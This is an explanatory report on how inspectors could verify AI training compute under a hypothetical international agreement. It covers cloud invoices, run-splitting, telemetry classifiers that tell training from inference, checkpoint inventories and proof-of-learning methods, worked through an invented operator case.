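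The provider wants payment for every hour it supplied, and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it never had. An invoice paid in full by a customer unrelated to the provider is therefore good evidence of how much time the customer bought. Neither side loses money if the invoice describes the work wrongly, so it adds very little support to the claims about type, model or purpose.

This protection disappears when the buyer and seller are really the same party. FOCUS has separate fields for the company that provides a service, the one that issues the invoice, the one that hosts the machines and the one that generates the data. FOCUS's *Examples* shows how the entries change with the type of purchase:

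| Purchase | Provider | Invoice issuer | Host | Data generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| From a reseller that reveals the host | Reseller | Reseller | Cloud company | Reseller |
| From a reseller that hides the host | Reseller | Reseller | Reseller | Reseller |
| From the company's own data center | The company | The company | The company | The company |

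In the last row, the company is also the customer. One department charges another, no money leaves the firm, and nobody outside has a reason to dispute the hours billed. For many of the runs relevant to an agreement, an internal charge like this may be the only bill.

Affiliation between a cloud provider and its customer is harder to spot, and it can give two separate companies a shared interest in a false invoice. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, and warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both partners gain from faster AI development. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and eventually rules that keep providers and customers sufficiently independent.

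Even an honest reseller can make it harder to trace which chips a publisher used. The cloud company's records may name only the reseller as the customer, while the reseller's bill may not show whose machines did the work. An inspector would need both sets of records, and some way to match them, to connect the publisher to particular chips. If the reseller belongs to the operator or the publisher, its bill is not independent evidence.

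### One training run, several bills

Even accurate bills from independent providers can mislead when each shows only part of the work. In compute structuring, a developer divides one training run among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, and no single bill would look alarming. The name comes from finance, where criminals split a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report.

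Heim and colleagues think a single provider could fairly easily detect a developer splitting a run across accounts to stay under a compute threshold, because it can see all its own accounts. If the run is split across several providers, nobody can see the whole run. They were somewhat reassured by the size of new models. If each generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last, and the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under it. But a run only slightly over the threshold would need far fewer.

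Seferis and Fist argue that providers could catch structuring by pooling their records. Each provider would first flag any job that might be training, using its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. The cut-offs would be deliberately low, such as 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶. Each customer's flagged jobs would then be added together if they ran in sequence, or if they ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed were too high, there would be an investigation.

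They present this as an argument from stated assumptions, not as an experiment. It needs five things to be true:

- fewer than ten or so cloud providers can host a frontier training run;
- providers record the relevant measurements for each job;
- providers know who their customers are;
- providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body;
- the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

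Sharing reports is the biggest obstacle. Seferis and Fist say that reports are only partly shared, and that the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one financial institutions use to exchange signs of fraud. That seems feasible within one country, but rival countries would have to tell each other who is doing the largest AI projects. Knowing the customers is not easy either, since totals for two front companies have to be added together if the same people own both.

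*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* raises a sharper objection, that this defence fails if tenants can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist partly answer this by arguing that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth that training needs, so the job still gets flagged. Somebody would then have to separate the disguised runs from the honest jobs that were also flagged, and there could be many of those. Seferis and Fist want a speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train below it. For 10²⁶ operations over three years, the limit is about 10¹⁸ per second, which is the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. With the invented agreement's threshold of 10²⁵, the limit equals about 107 chips, or 14 machines. Many ordinary customers rent more than that, and an investigator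 who can't tell training from inference would have to question them all.

The method also assumes that providers report honestly. It is aimed at tenants and would not detect an operator that leaves its own training out of the pooled records.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail, even with honest providers, if the separate parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. They thought such training unlikely at the frontier because the published experiments used only four servers of eight chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer training methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but leaves it uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. Those models are still small, but if the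 approach scales, network traffic will no longer show which jobs belong together. Providers could still add up everything a customer rented, related or not, but then any company with enough separate projects would look suspicious.

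## Can utilization and power readings tell training from inference?

Neither the job history nor the bill records whether the chips trained a model or ran one. Telemetry might show it, because training and inference use a chip differently. In the invented case, the operator could hand over readings of power, memory and activity from all 4,096 chips that the "translate-archive" job held. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such readings separate training from inference quite well if they are recorded in detail while the job runs. An inspector who asks for them months later would find it harder to tell the two apart, because monitoring systems discard most of that detail.

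### How the two differ inside a chip

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a large table of weights. Inference needs only forward passes through these layers, but reading a prompt and writing a response load the chip very differently. The chip processes many prompt tokens at once, so its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. The model writes its response one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each token, so speed is limited by how fast memory can supply them.

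Training repeats a longer cycle, called a step. The program runs a forward pass on a batch of text, compares the predictions with the real text, and then runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights. This update involves little arithmetic and a lot of reading and writing in memory, so the chip's power draw dips for a moment. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update does the most to make training recognisable.

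When many chips train one model together, they exchange results at every step, so their network traffic repeats at the same interval as the swings in their power draw. Chips that run separate copies of a finished model exchange little data, although a model too big for one chip needs some traffic among the chips that share each copy.

The length of a training step determines how often readings are needed. Suppose the 4,096 chips were secretly training a model with 100 billion weights, on 16 million tokens per step. At six operations per weight for each token, a step takes 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which H100s at 40% utilization would finish in about six seconds. One reading per second would show this cycle, but one per minute would not. The dip at the end of a step can be far shorter than the step itself, so even one reading per second will often miss it.

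Simpler measures don't work well. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, includes a test of one such measure, how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 workloads that were not training, 101 fell inside the range typical of training, including many in which a model was reading prompts. A single snapshot of a busy chip therefore can't reliably show whether it is training a model, and a classifier has to use how the readings change over time.

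### What classifiers have achieved

In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers could classify their customers' work. The best evidence they cited was a 95% success rate at telling apart ten AI model designs, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT cluster. They warned that this result might not carry over to frontier clusters. Telling model designs apart is also a different task from telling training from inference. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no published study of how often power readings falsely indicate training.

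Rahman and Tajdari's study, which appeared two months later, is the closest to an inspector's situation because it uses nine counters that NVIDIA's chips already offer to any operator. The counters cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. They don't cover traffic over the faster links that join chips directly, so a classifier can detect that traffic only through its effects on power and activity.

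The researchers read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop part to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They split the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, swings and signs of repetition. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labelled each window.

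The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). All test windows came from runs that the classifier had not been trained on. This result must include some disguised training, of kinds that the classifier had been trained on, because it covers 1,396 runs and only 983 runs in total were undisguised. The paper nevertheless presents it as a baseline without disguises.

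A disguise that is not in the classifier's training data is a better test of how it would perform against an adversary. For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. To measure how well it detected a new disguise, they removed every example of that disguise from the training data and kept the others.

| Class of disguise | Detected by a classifier that knows no disguises | Detected by a classifier that knows other disguises |
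|---|---|---|
| Manipulating how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations, on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Disguises spread over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

The mean for unseen disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the last row included. (Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted the mean as 98.2%, but that figure is the overall accuracy.) The classifier detected every disguise once it had been trained on examples of it.

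This pattern helps inspectors who examine past jobs, because an operator can only tailor a disguise to the classifiers that exist when the job runs. If the original readings survive, an inspector can run new classifiers on them years later, including ones trained on disguises that nobody outside the company knew about at the time.

The experiments used at most eight chips in one machine, so they were small compared with the job in the invented case. Rahman and Tajdari say their data has a gap for serving many users at once, which is what the invented cluster was supposed to be doing. They also assume that the operator can't falsify or replay the readings, which today's chips don't guarantee.

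### Measuring from outside

Using the inspector's own sensor avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cable of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and sampled the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work, from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI programs, and 680 traces of disguised training. For AI models not in its training data, their classifier correctly labeled the work as training, inference or non-AI 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

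The researchers tried four classes of disguise, again holding each one out in turn. The classifier caught at least 99% of the traces from three of them. It caught between 48% and 88% from the fourth, which mixes small updates into a stream of inference. Adding a rule that looks for the dip at the optimizer update raised that to at least 98%. However, they devised the rule after seeing the classifier fail, so this result is less convincing than one against a disguise they hadn't prepared for.

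Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. Over three months at 40% utilization, the invented cluster could do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undisguised training. A 69% slowdown would leave about 9.5 × 10²⁴, slightly below the agreement's threshold of 10²⁵. The slowdown on a frontier run could be quite different, but an operator that wants to hide a run has to allow for it.

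Kimpson used the same kind of coil and chip to test only whether the chip was doing anything other than its declared work. His detector learned from recordings of the declared work, without any examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. Its weak point is the reference recording of the declared work. If an operator trains while the inspector makes that recording, the monitor can miss later training and still behave normally on honest work. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, because ordinary non-AI programs set it off too.

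An inspector can also give the chip a task and time the response. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes four such tests for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. In one, the inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at random times, sends queries that the chip can answer quickly only if the data are still there. Responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the host's memory. Running a large language model alongside the test also pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay. Two of the other tests are puzzles that take longer when the chip is busy with something else, and the last is a matrix multiplication that competes with AI work for the same circuits.

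These measurements show whether a chip is busy and how full its memory is. Monfared and colleagues did not test whether their measurements can separate training from inference and give no error rates.

None of these external methods can recover past activity. A coil records nothing until someone attaches it, and a chip's response today doesn't show what it did in March. Of the methods described here, only the one based on built-in counters could work from records an operator might already have.

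### Three flags in four are wrong

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its importance depends on how common training is. Suppose 1% of a cluster's windows are training. Of every 10,000 windows, 100 are then training, and the classifier flags about 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, which is about 303. So 402 windows carry a flag and only 99 of them are training, or about 25%. In general, if *p* is the share of windows that are training:

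share of flags that are correct = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

If half of all windows are training, 97% of the same classifier's flags are correct. Rahman and Tajdari report a similar figure, 97.4%, from a collection in which well over half the runs were training. An inspector should expect a much lower figure on a cluster that really does serve users.

Monitoring 4,096 chips for 21 days produces about 248 million half-minute windows. If the translation job was entirely what it was declared to be and the error rate carried over, about 7.6 million of those windows would still be flagged.

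An inspector would therefore look for repeated flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong. If errors were independent from one window to the next, honest work would trigger this rule 0.027% of the time with Rahman and Tajdari's rates. With 1% of the time spent on training, an alarm would be right about 97% of the time instead of 25%.

In practice the windows aren't independent. In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, adjacent windows overlap by half, so they share 15 seconds of readings. Even windows hours apart come from the same program on the same chips. If a program that isn't training resembles training in one window, it will probably do so in the next thousand, and the extra flags add almost no evidence.

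Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier, which was trained on both ordinary and disguised work, on his own recordings. It labelled as training every window in which the model was reading prompts. Requiring repeated flags would not have helped, because all the windows were wrong for the same reason. A version trained without disguised work wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the same windows, but it missed one of his hidden training runs. A legitimate translation job has to read every page it translates, so it could set off the first classifier repeatedly for three weeks.

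Repeated flags are stronger evidence when they come from different days, chips and instruments, because they are then less likely to share a cause. The inspector could also have the operator rerun part of the translation job under observation. If the classifier flags 4% of windows in the rerun and 40% in the original records, the difference needs an explanation, whatever the classifier's usual error rate. The rerun would have to cover several days, because Kimpson found that a reference taken from a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

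His false-alarm result also needs caution. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour. Even if the rate held for busy chips, 4,096 of them would produce about 234,000 false alarms in 21 days.

### What remains months later

Detailed telemetry takes up a lot of space. Nine counters, read once a second on 4,096 chips for 21 days, produce about 67 billion readings. Engineers mostly want these for current faults, so monitoring systems delete old readings or replace them with averages.

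Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system common on Kubernetes clusters, takes a reading once a minute and deletes it after 15 days unless the operator changes the settings. Amazon's CloudWatch keeps readings taken more than once a minute for three hours, one-minute figures for 15 days, five-minute figures for 63 days and hourly figures for 455 days. Thanos, an add-on that stores Prometheus data for longer, also produces five-minute and hourly summaries, but it can keep the original readings for as long as the operator chooses.

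In the invented case, the inspector asks about the cluster after three months of monitoring it. If the translation job ran in the first month, an operator using Prometheus with its default settings would have no readings of the job, and one using CloudWatch would have hourly figures. Some operators keep more. The Perlmutter study had a month of readings taken every ten seconds.

Averaging destroys some signals and leaves others almost intact:

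| Signal | What an hourly average leaves |
|---|---|
| Total energy | All of it: average power multiplied by time |
| Memory in use | The usual level, but not how it filled up at the start |
| Highest and lowest power | Nothing, unless the system stores them separately, as CloudWatch and Thanos do |
| Daily rise and fall in activity | Nearly all of it |
| The rhythm of training steps | Nothing |
| Dips at the optimizer update | Nothing |

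Averaging removes the signals that a classifier relies on most to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari recommend two stages. The first separates AI from other work and relies heavily on levels, such as peak memory and sustained power. The second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari deliberately removed levels from this stage because they vary between chip models and an operator can imitate them, so it uses only the shape and repetition of the readings within a window. Hourly figures might therefore still show that a job was AI work, but they would probably reveal little about whether it was training or inference. Nobody appears to have tested either stage on averaged data, and the accuracies reported for live readings shouldn't be applied to an archive.

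The daily rise and fall can help to check a claim that the chips served a chatbot. But the operator in the invented case claims to have been translating an archive, and a translation job runs at a constant pace, as a training run does, so the daily pattern can't tell the two apart.

Total energy would help if it fixed the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how far it does, on the assumption that the inspector has a perfect meter and knows that the declared work really ran. The total has three parts:

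energy = declared operations × their average cost + hidden operations × their average cost + overhead

The inspector knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations. The two averages for energy per operation are uncertain, and so is the overhead, which includes cooling and idle power. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. The same total could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

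The researchers measured these ranges on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. They expressed the hidden computing that a meter could miss as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. One schedule they tried hid at least 0.41. The share fell to 0.059 when the inspector could rerun the declared work under the conditions observed at the time and every other restriction they considered was in place.

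Over three months, the invented cluster could do about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. If the A100 figures applied to it, a share of 0.41 would leave room for 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work, three times the threshold, while a share of 0.059 would leave room for 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. An energy total can therefore help only an inspector who knows much more about the job than an archive of hourly averages contains. Kimpson and colleagues were estimating how much computing ran, so even their tightest bound doesn't show what type of work the declared job was.

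The energy figure is more informative if the bill also includes a token count. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same model and number of tokens. If a job used about three times the energy that inference would need for the billed tokens, inference is a poor explanation. This test works only if the token count was reported honestly and the inspector has a good estimate of how efficiently the chips were running.

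### Work that is both

Even with better readings, some workloads would not fit cleanly into either training or inference. The largest such case is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers by inference as part of its training. If separate chips generate those answers, their readings will correctly indicate inference throughout the training run.

Suppose the model generates ten tokens for every token it is then trained on. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on one takes six, so inference accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77% of the computing. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would contain only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work that looks like training. Whether the operator should have reported the run depends on whether the agreement counts all the computing the run needed or only the computing that changes weights, and even an accurate classifier can't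 settle that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

Work that is not training can also look like training. Some of Kimpson's test runs carried out every part of a training step and then discarded the update, so no model changed. This was not training by the usual definition, but a chip behaves almost exactly the same way in both cases, and Kimpson's detector flagged every window of these runs as training.

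Inference can also produce training data for another model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text that another has written, so some of the computation behind the new model was inference, perhaps run months earlier under a different job name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to get around a limit on training compute, and notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking for it.

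*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) proposes that managers of public computing facilities use workload classification to check that researchers use the machines for their stated purposes. This would work when the stated purpose allows only one type of computing. For example, a researcher who asked for time to test finished models would have to explain readings that show weeks of training. But classification would not settle the invented case, because translating for sale and translating to produce training text are both inference. To tell those apart, an inspector would have to trace the files after they left the chips.

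## What do stored model checkpoints show?

A cluster's storage may still hold copies of the models that ran or trained there long after detailed telemetry has disappeared. In the invented case, the operator could hand over a listing of everything in storage: the publisher's archive, the translations, and a 200-gigabyte (GB) file containing the translation model's 100 billion weights. The operator would point out that the listing includes no training checkpoints. Their absence does little to support the operator's account, although finding any would badly damage it.

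### What a training program saves

An operator needs only a model's weights to serve users. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, at two bytes per weight.

A program that has to resume training needs much more. Most large training runs update the weights with an optimizer called Adam. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (the gradient is the direction and strength of the correction at each step) and another of their squares. The program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register very small corrections. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, counts 14 bytes per weight in total:

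| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for 70 billion weights | Needed to serve users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | Yes |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | |

According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a checkpoint must include the optimizer's state for training to restart successfully. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that without it, the first updates after a restart can be noisy or far too large. Translating an archive doesn't require the extra 840 GB of optimizer state. An operator who stores it was almost certainly training the model, or got the files from someone who was.

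The size of a checkpoint gives only a rough idea of the size of the model, because the number of bytes stored per weight varies. If a checkpoint saved during training with the Adam optimizer takes 14 bytes per weight, a 980 GB checkpoint holds 70 billion weights. NVIDIA's developer site uses different assumptions and estimates about 12 bytes. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) describes how the Muon optimizer keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. This would reduce the total from 14 bytes to 10, so the same checkpoint could hold 98 billion weights trained with Muon. It could also hold 490 billion weights and no training state, but the inspector can rule that out if the listing shows a separate optimizer file.

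### Reading an inventory

A checkpoint inventory typically lists file names, sizes and dates. The names often include the training step, and some systems also store each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If an inspector finds a series of 980 GB checkpoints whose step numbers rise with their dates, that is good evidence that somebody trained a model. The sizes and step numbers also show roughly how large the model was and how far the run went. If the hashes differ, the contents changed between saves. The inspector can also use the hashes to check that any files the operator later hands over match those in the inventory.

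*Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) gives the sizes of checkpoints from several published models, which makes it possible to test how well size predicts the number of weights. The third column below divides each size by two bytes for 16-bit numbers or four for 32-bit numbers:

| Model | Checkpoint size and stated format | Weights implied by size | Actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
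| BLOOM | 353 GB, 16-bit | 177 billion | 176 billion |
| OLMo | 28 GB, 32-bit | 7.0 billion | 7 billion |
| Amber | 14 GB, 16-bit | 7.0 billion | 6.74 billion |
| TransNormer | 30 GB, 16-bit | 15 billion | 7 billion |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 GB, 32-bit | 0.38 billion | 0.124 billion |

The method works well for the first three models and badly for TransNormer and GPT-2. TransNormer's checkpoints are the right size for 32-bit numbers, although the stated format is different. GPT-2's checkpoints are about the size of 32-bit weights plus the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight, so they probably include the optimizer's state.

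An inspector who knows the number of weights and the number of training tokens can then apply the standard estimate for training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The total number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step. For example, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens. That is about 8.8 billion tokens and 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

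Now suppose the invented operator's storage did contain checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model, the last of them from step 2,000,000. At 16 million tokens per step, the model trained on 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is over the agreement's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the listing probably doesn't include the number of tokens per step, which is normally in a settings file. If the operator claims it was 4 million, the estimate falls to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would not have needed a report.

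File dates help test that claim. At 40% utilization, all 10,000 chips would need about 39 days to do 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the checkpoints start near step zero and span 39 days, the higher estimate fits. The lower one would mean the chips ran at only 10% utilization, which the operator would have to explain. If the checkpoints span only five days, the higher estimate exceeds what the chips could do in that time, even with 8-bit numbers, so some of the figures are wrong or part of the run took place elsewhere.

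The formula can also be badly wrong for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The formula needs the number of weights used per token, but a checkpoint contains all of them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion per token, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). An inspector who used its full size would overestimate the computing by a factor of about 31. The formula can also underestimate the computing, because the step numbers may cover only the latest stage of training if the run started from an existing model, and because it leaves out the computing used to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

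### Opening the files

An inspector who can open the checkpoints can see the number of weights and the optimizer instead of guessing them, and can run each saved model on the same text. If the series is genuine, later models should generally predict the text better than earlier ones. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the improvement follows scaling laws, the fairly regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing used to train it.

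A checkpoint's contents don't show where it was trained. A checkpoint trained on another cluster and copied to this one is identical to one trained here. To connect a checkpoint to the disputed chips, the inspector needs other records, such as a log of a job that wrote to the checkpoint's directory on the dates its files were saved.

Stored weights can also help an honest operator. In the invented case, the inspector could take a random sample of the archive, run it through the stored translation model and compare the results with the translations that the publisher received. Repeating inference exactly is hard because programs often choose words partly at random and rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and think operators can remove all of them with fairly simple methods. A match would be strong evidence that this model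 produced the sampled translations, but the cluster could also have done other work.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Sometimes the operator admits to training and the dispute is about what it trained. It might claim, for instance, that the chips spent three months on a model that the agreement allows. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to test such a claim without repeating the whole run. They had ownership disputes in mind, where the person who trained a model should have records that a thief doesn't. With the operator as the party making the claim, it works as follows:

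1. During training, the operator saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which data it used in each step, a hash of those data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.
2. The operator encrypts this record for the inspector and signs it. It can also publish the signature with a time stamp, which makes it harder to change the record later.
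3. The inspector checks the starting weights. They should look like random numbers from the declared distribution, or come from an earlier model with its own proof.
4. The inspector measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves from each pass through the data.
5. For each selected pair, the inspector loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against their hashes and repeats the *k* steps.
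6. The inspector compares the result with the operator's later checkpoint. If the difference is below a set tolerance, the segment passes.

The tolerance is necessary because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes rounding differences that are tiny at first but grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated a single step, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the error was about 96% of that distance. An inspector therefore has to re-run short segments. In the study, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as many engineers already do, kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

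"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" argued that a false proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. Later papers disproved this by producing false proofs that passed the original test and took less computing. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or invent or reorder training data so that each update moves the weights where the forger wants them.

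International inspection is also harder than resolving a dispute with a thief. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that an operator has the true training record and can alter it. The operator may also be willing to spend more on a false proof than the original training cost, if that would hide a violation.

### Making false proofs harder

Choi and colleagues tried to close these gaps, first by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator hashes the dataset, combines the hash with a short random number, and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order. Changing a single document changes both, so the operator can't easily tailor the data to steer the model.

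Their second defence uses the fact that a language model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. If the operator says it used certain documents between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the checkpoint from step 2,000 should show an unusually large improvement on them. The inspector only has to run the model on a sample of the documents. Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a 1% sample, their new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

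They tried several kinds of false record on GPT-2:

| False record | How an inspector can detect it |
|---|---|
| The operator joins two separate runs | The weights jump at the join, and the later model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| The operator fills a gap with blends of two checkpoints | The blended models show no special memory of the latest data |
| The operator lists data it never used | Too many of the listed documents show no memory effect |
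| The operator leaves out data it did use | Re-running the segment gives different weights |

The last case matters most if an agreement bans certain training data. An inspector can't test a model's memory of documents that the operator never disclosed, so in these experiments the only option was to re-run the segment. Re-running detected even an extra 5% of computer code in a segment of ordinary web text. But the inspector has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments would escape detection. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the operator can't fix the data in advance.

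Baker and colleagues describe another attack, in which the supposed training code overwrites the weights with prepared values hidden in the data. Re-running this code would reproduce the operator's checkpoints perfectly. They suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program, in which only gradients can change the weights. They note that researchers have done few experiments on such defences.

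Shavit notes that an operator has to commit to a training record before it knows which tests the inspector will use. This gives inspectors an advantage, because they can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### Snapshots that the operator doesn't choose

An operator that denies doing any training will not volunteer checkpoints for these tests, so Shavit's proposal has the chips record evidence automatically. At random moments, the firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory. The firmware would keep a hash of the copy on the chip or send the hash to a server that the inspector trusts. The operator would store the copy.

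Later, the inspector would choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a record of how they were trained. Both sides would then test the record with methods like proof-of-learning, on a small separate cluster that keeps the weights and data confidential.

Shavit's method gives the number of chips an inspector would have to examine. Suppose each chip in the invented cluster takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the threshold, so suppose the run does another 10²⁵ FLOP in those 30 days. Even with chips running at full speed, that would take about 39% of the cluster's 10,000 chips. A randomly chosen chip then has a 37% chance of holding incriminating evidence, and examining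 six chips gives the inspector about a 94% chance of finding some.

An operator can delete a checkpoint from ordinary storage and claim that it never existed, but it can't easily do that when a chip holds the checkpoint's hash. A missing file then counts against the operator, which is why a few inspections are enough.

The proposal would require chips to run certain firmware before the disputed work began. It also doesn't cover computing that produces no model weights, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find a reliable way to tell such work from training, and the inspector would learn nothing about what those chips did.

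### Exact repetition and zero-knowledge proofs

Recent work tries to remove the tolerance for numerical error that proof-of-learning needs. If training gave exactly the same numbers every time, a forger could not pass off discrepancies as rounding errors. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, so deterministic training is possible for very large runs, at least on Google's own chips.

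Exact repetition slows training on NVIDIA's chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. In larger runs that also split the arithmetic of each layer across several chips, the existing settings for exact repetition can reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid this.

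One proposal is to combine exact repetition with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its private data. An operator could then prove facts about a training run without showing anyone the weights or the data. Existing systems are far too slow for this. One takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. A frontier run has very many steps and updates every weight. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving full training would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

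Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of that work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. The operator would publish hashes of the dataset, starting weights and model design before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. A device on the network would independently record traffic between machines. When the inspector picked a step, the operator would repeat it and prove that the results matched both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

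They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. They have not built it, and they list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which leaves out much of current frontier training. It also couldn't help with the invented operator's disputed three months unless the operator had published the hashes at the time.

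### Why missing checkpoints prove little

For past runs, inspectors have only the checkpoint files that survive, and companies have ordinary reasons to delete them, such as the storage space they take up. NVIDIA calculates that saving a 70-billion-weight model every 30 minutes writes 1.13 petabytes a month. Scality, which sells storage, advises customers to keep frequent partial checkpoints for only a week but to retain all the full ones. A vendor's advice doesn't show what AI companies do, but it suggests that deleting some checkpoints is more routine than deleting all of them. OLMo's developers kept enough for researchers to analyse 558 checkpoints. An inspector can't assume that an operator kept or deleted its checkpoints without knowing what it normally does.

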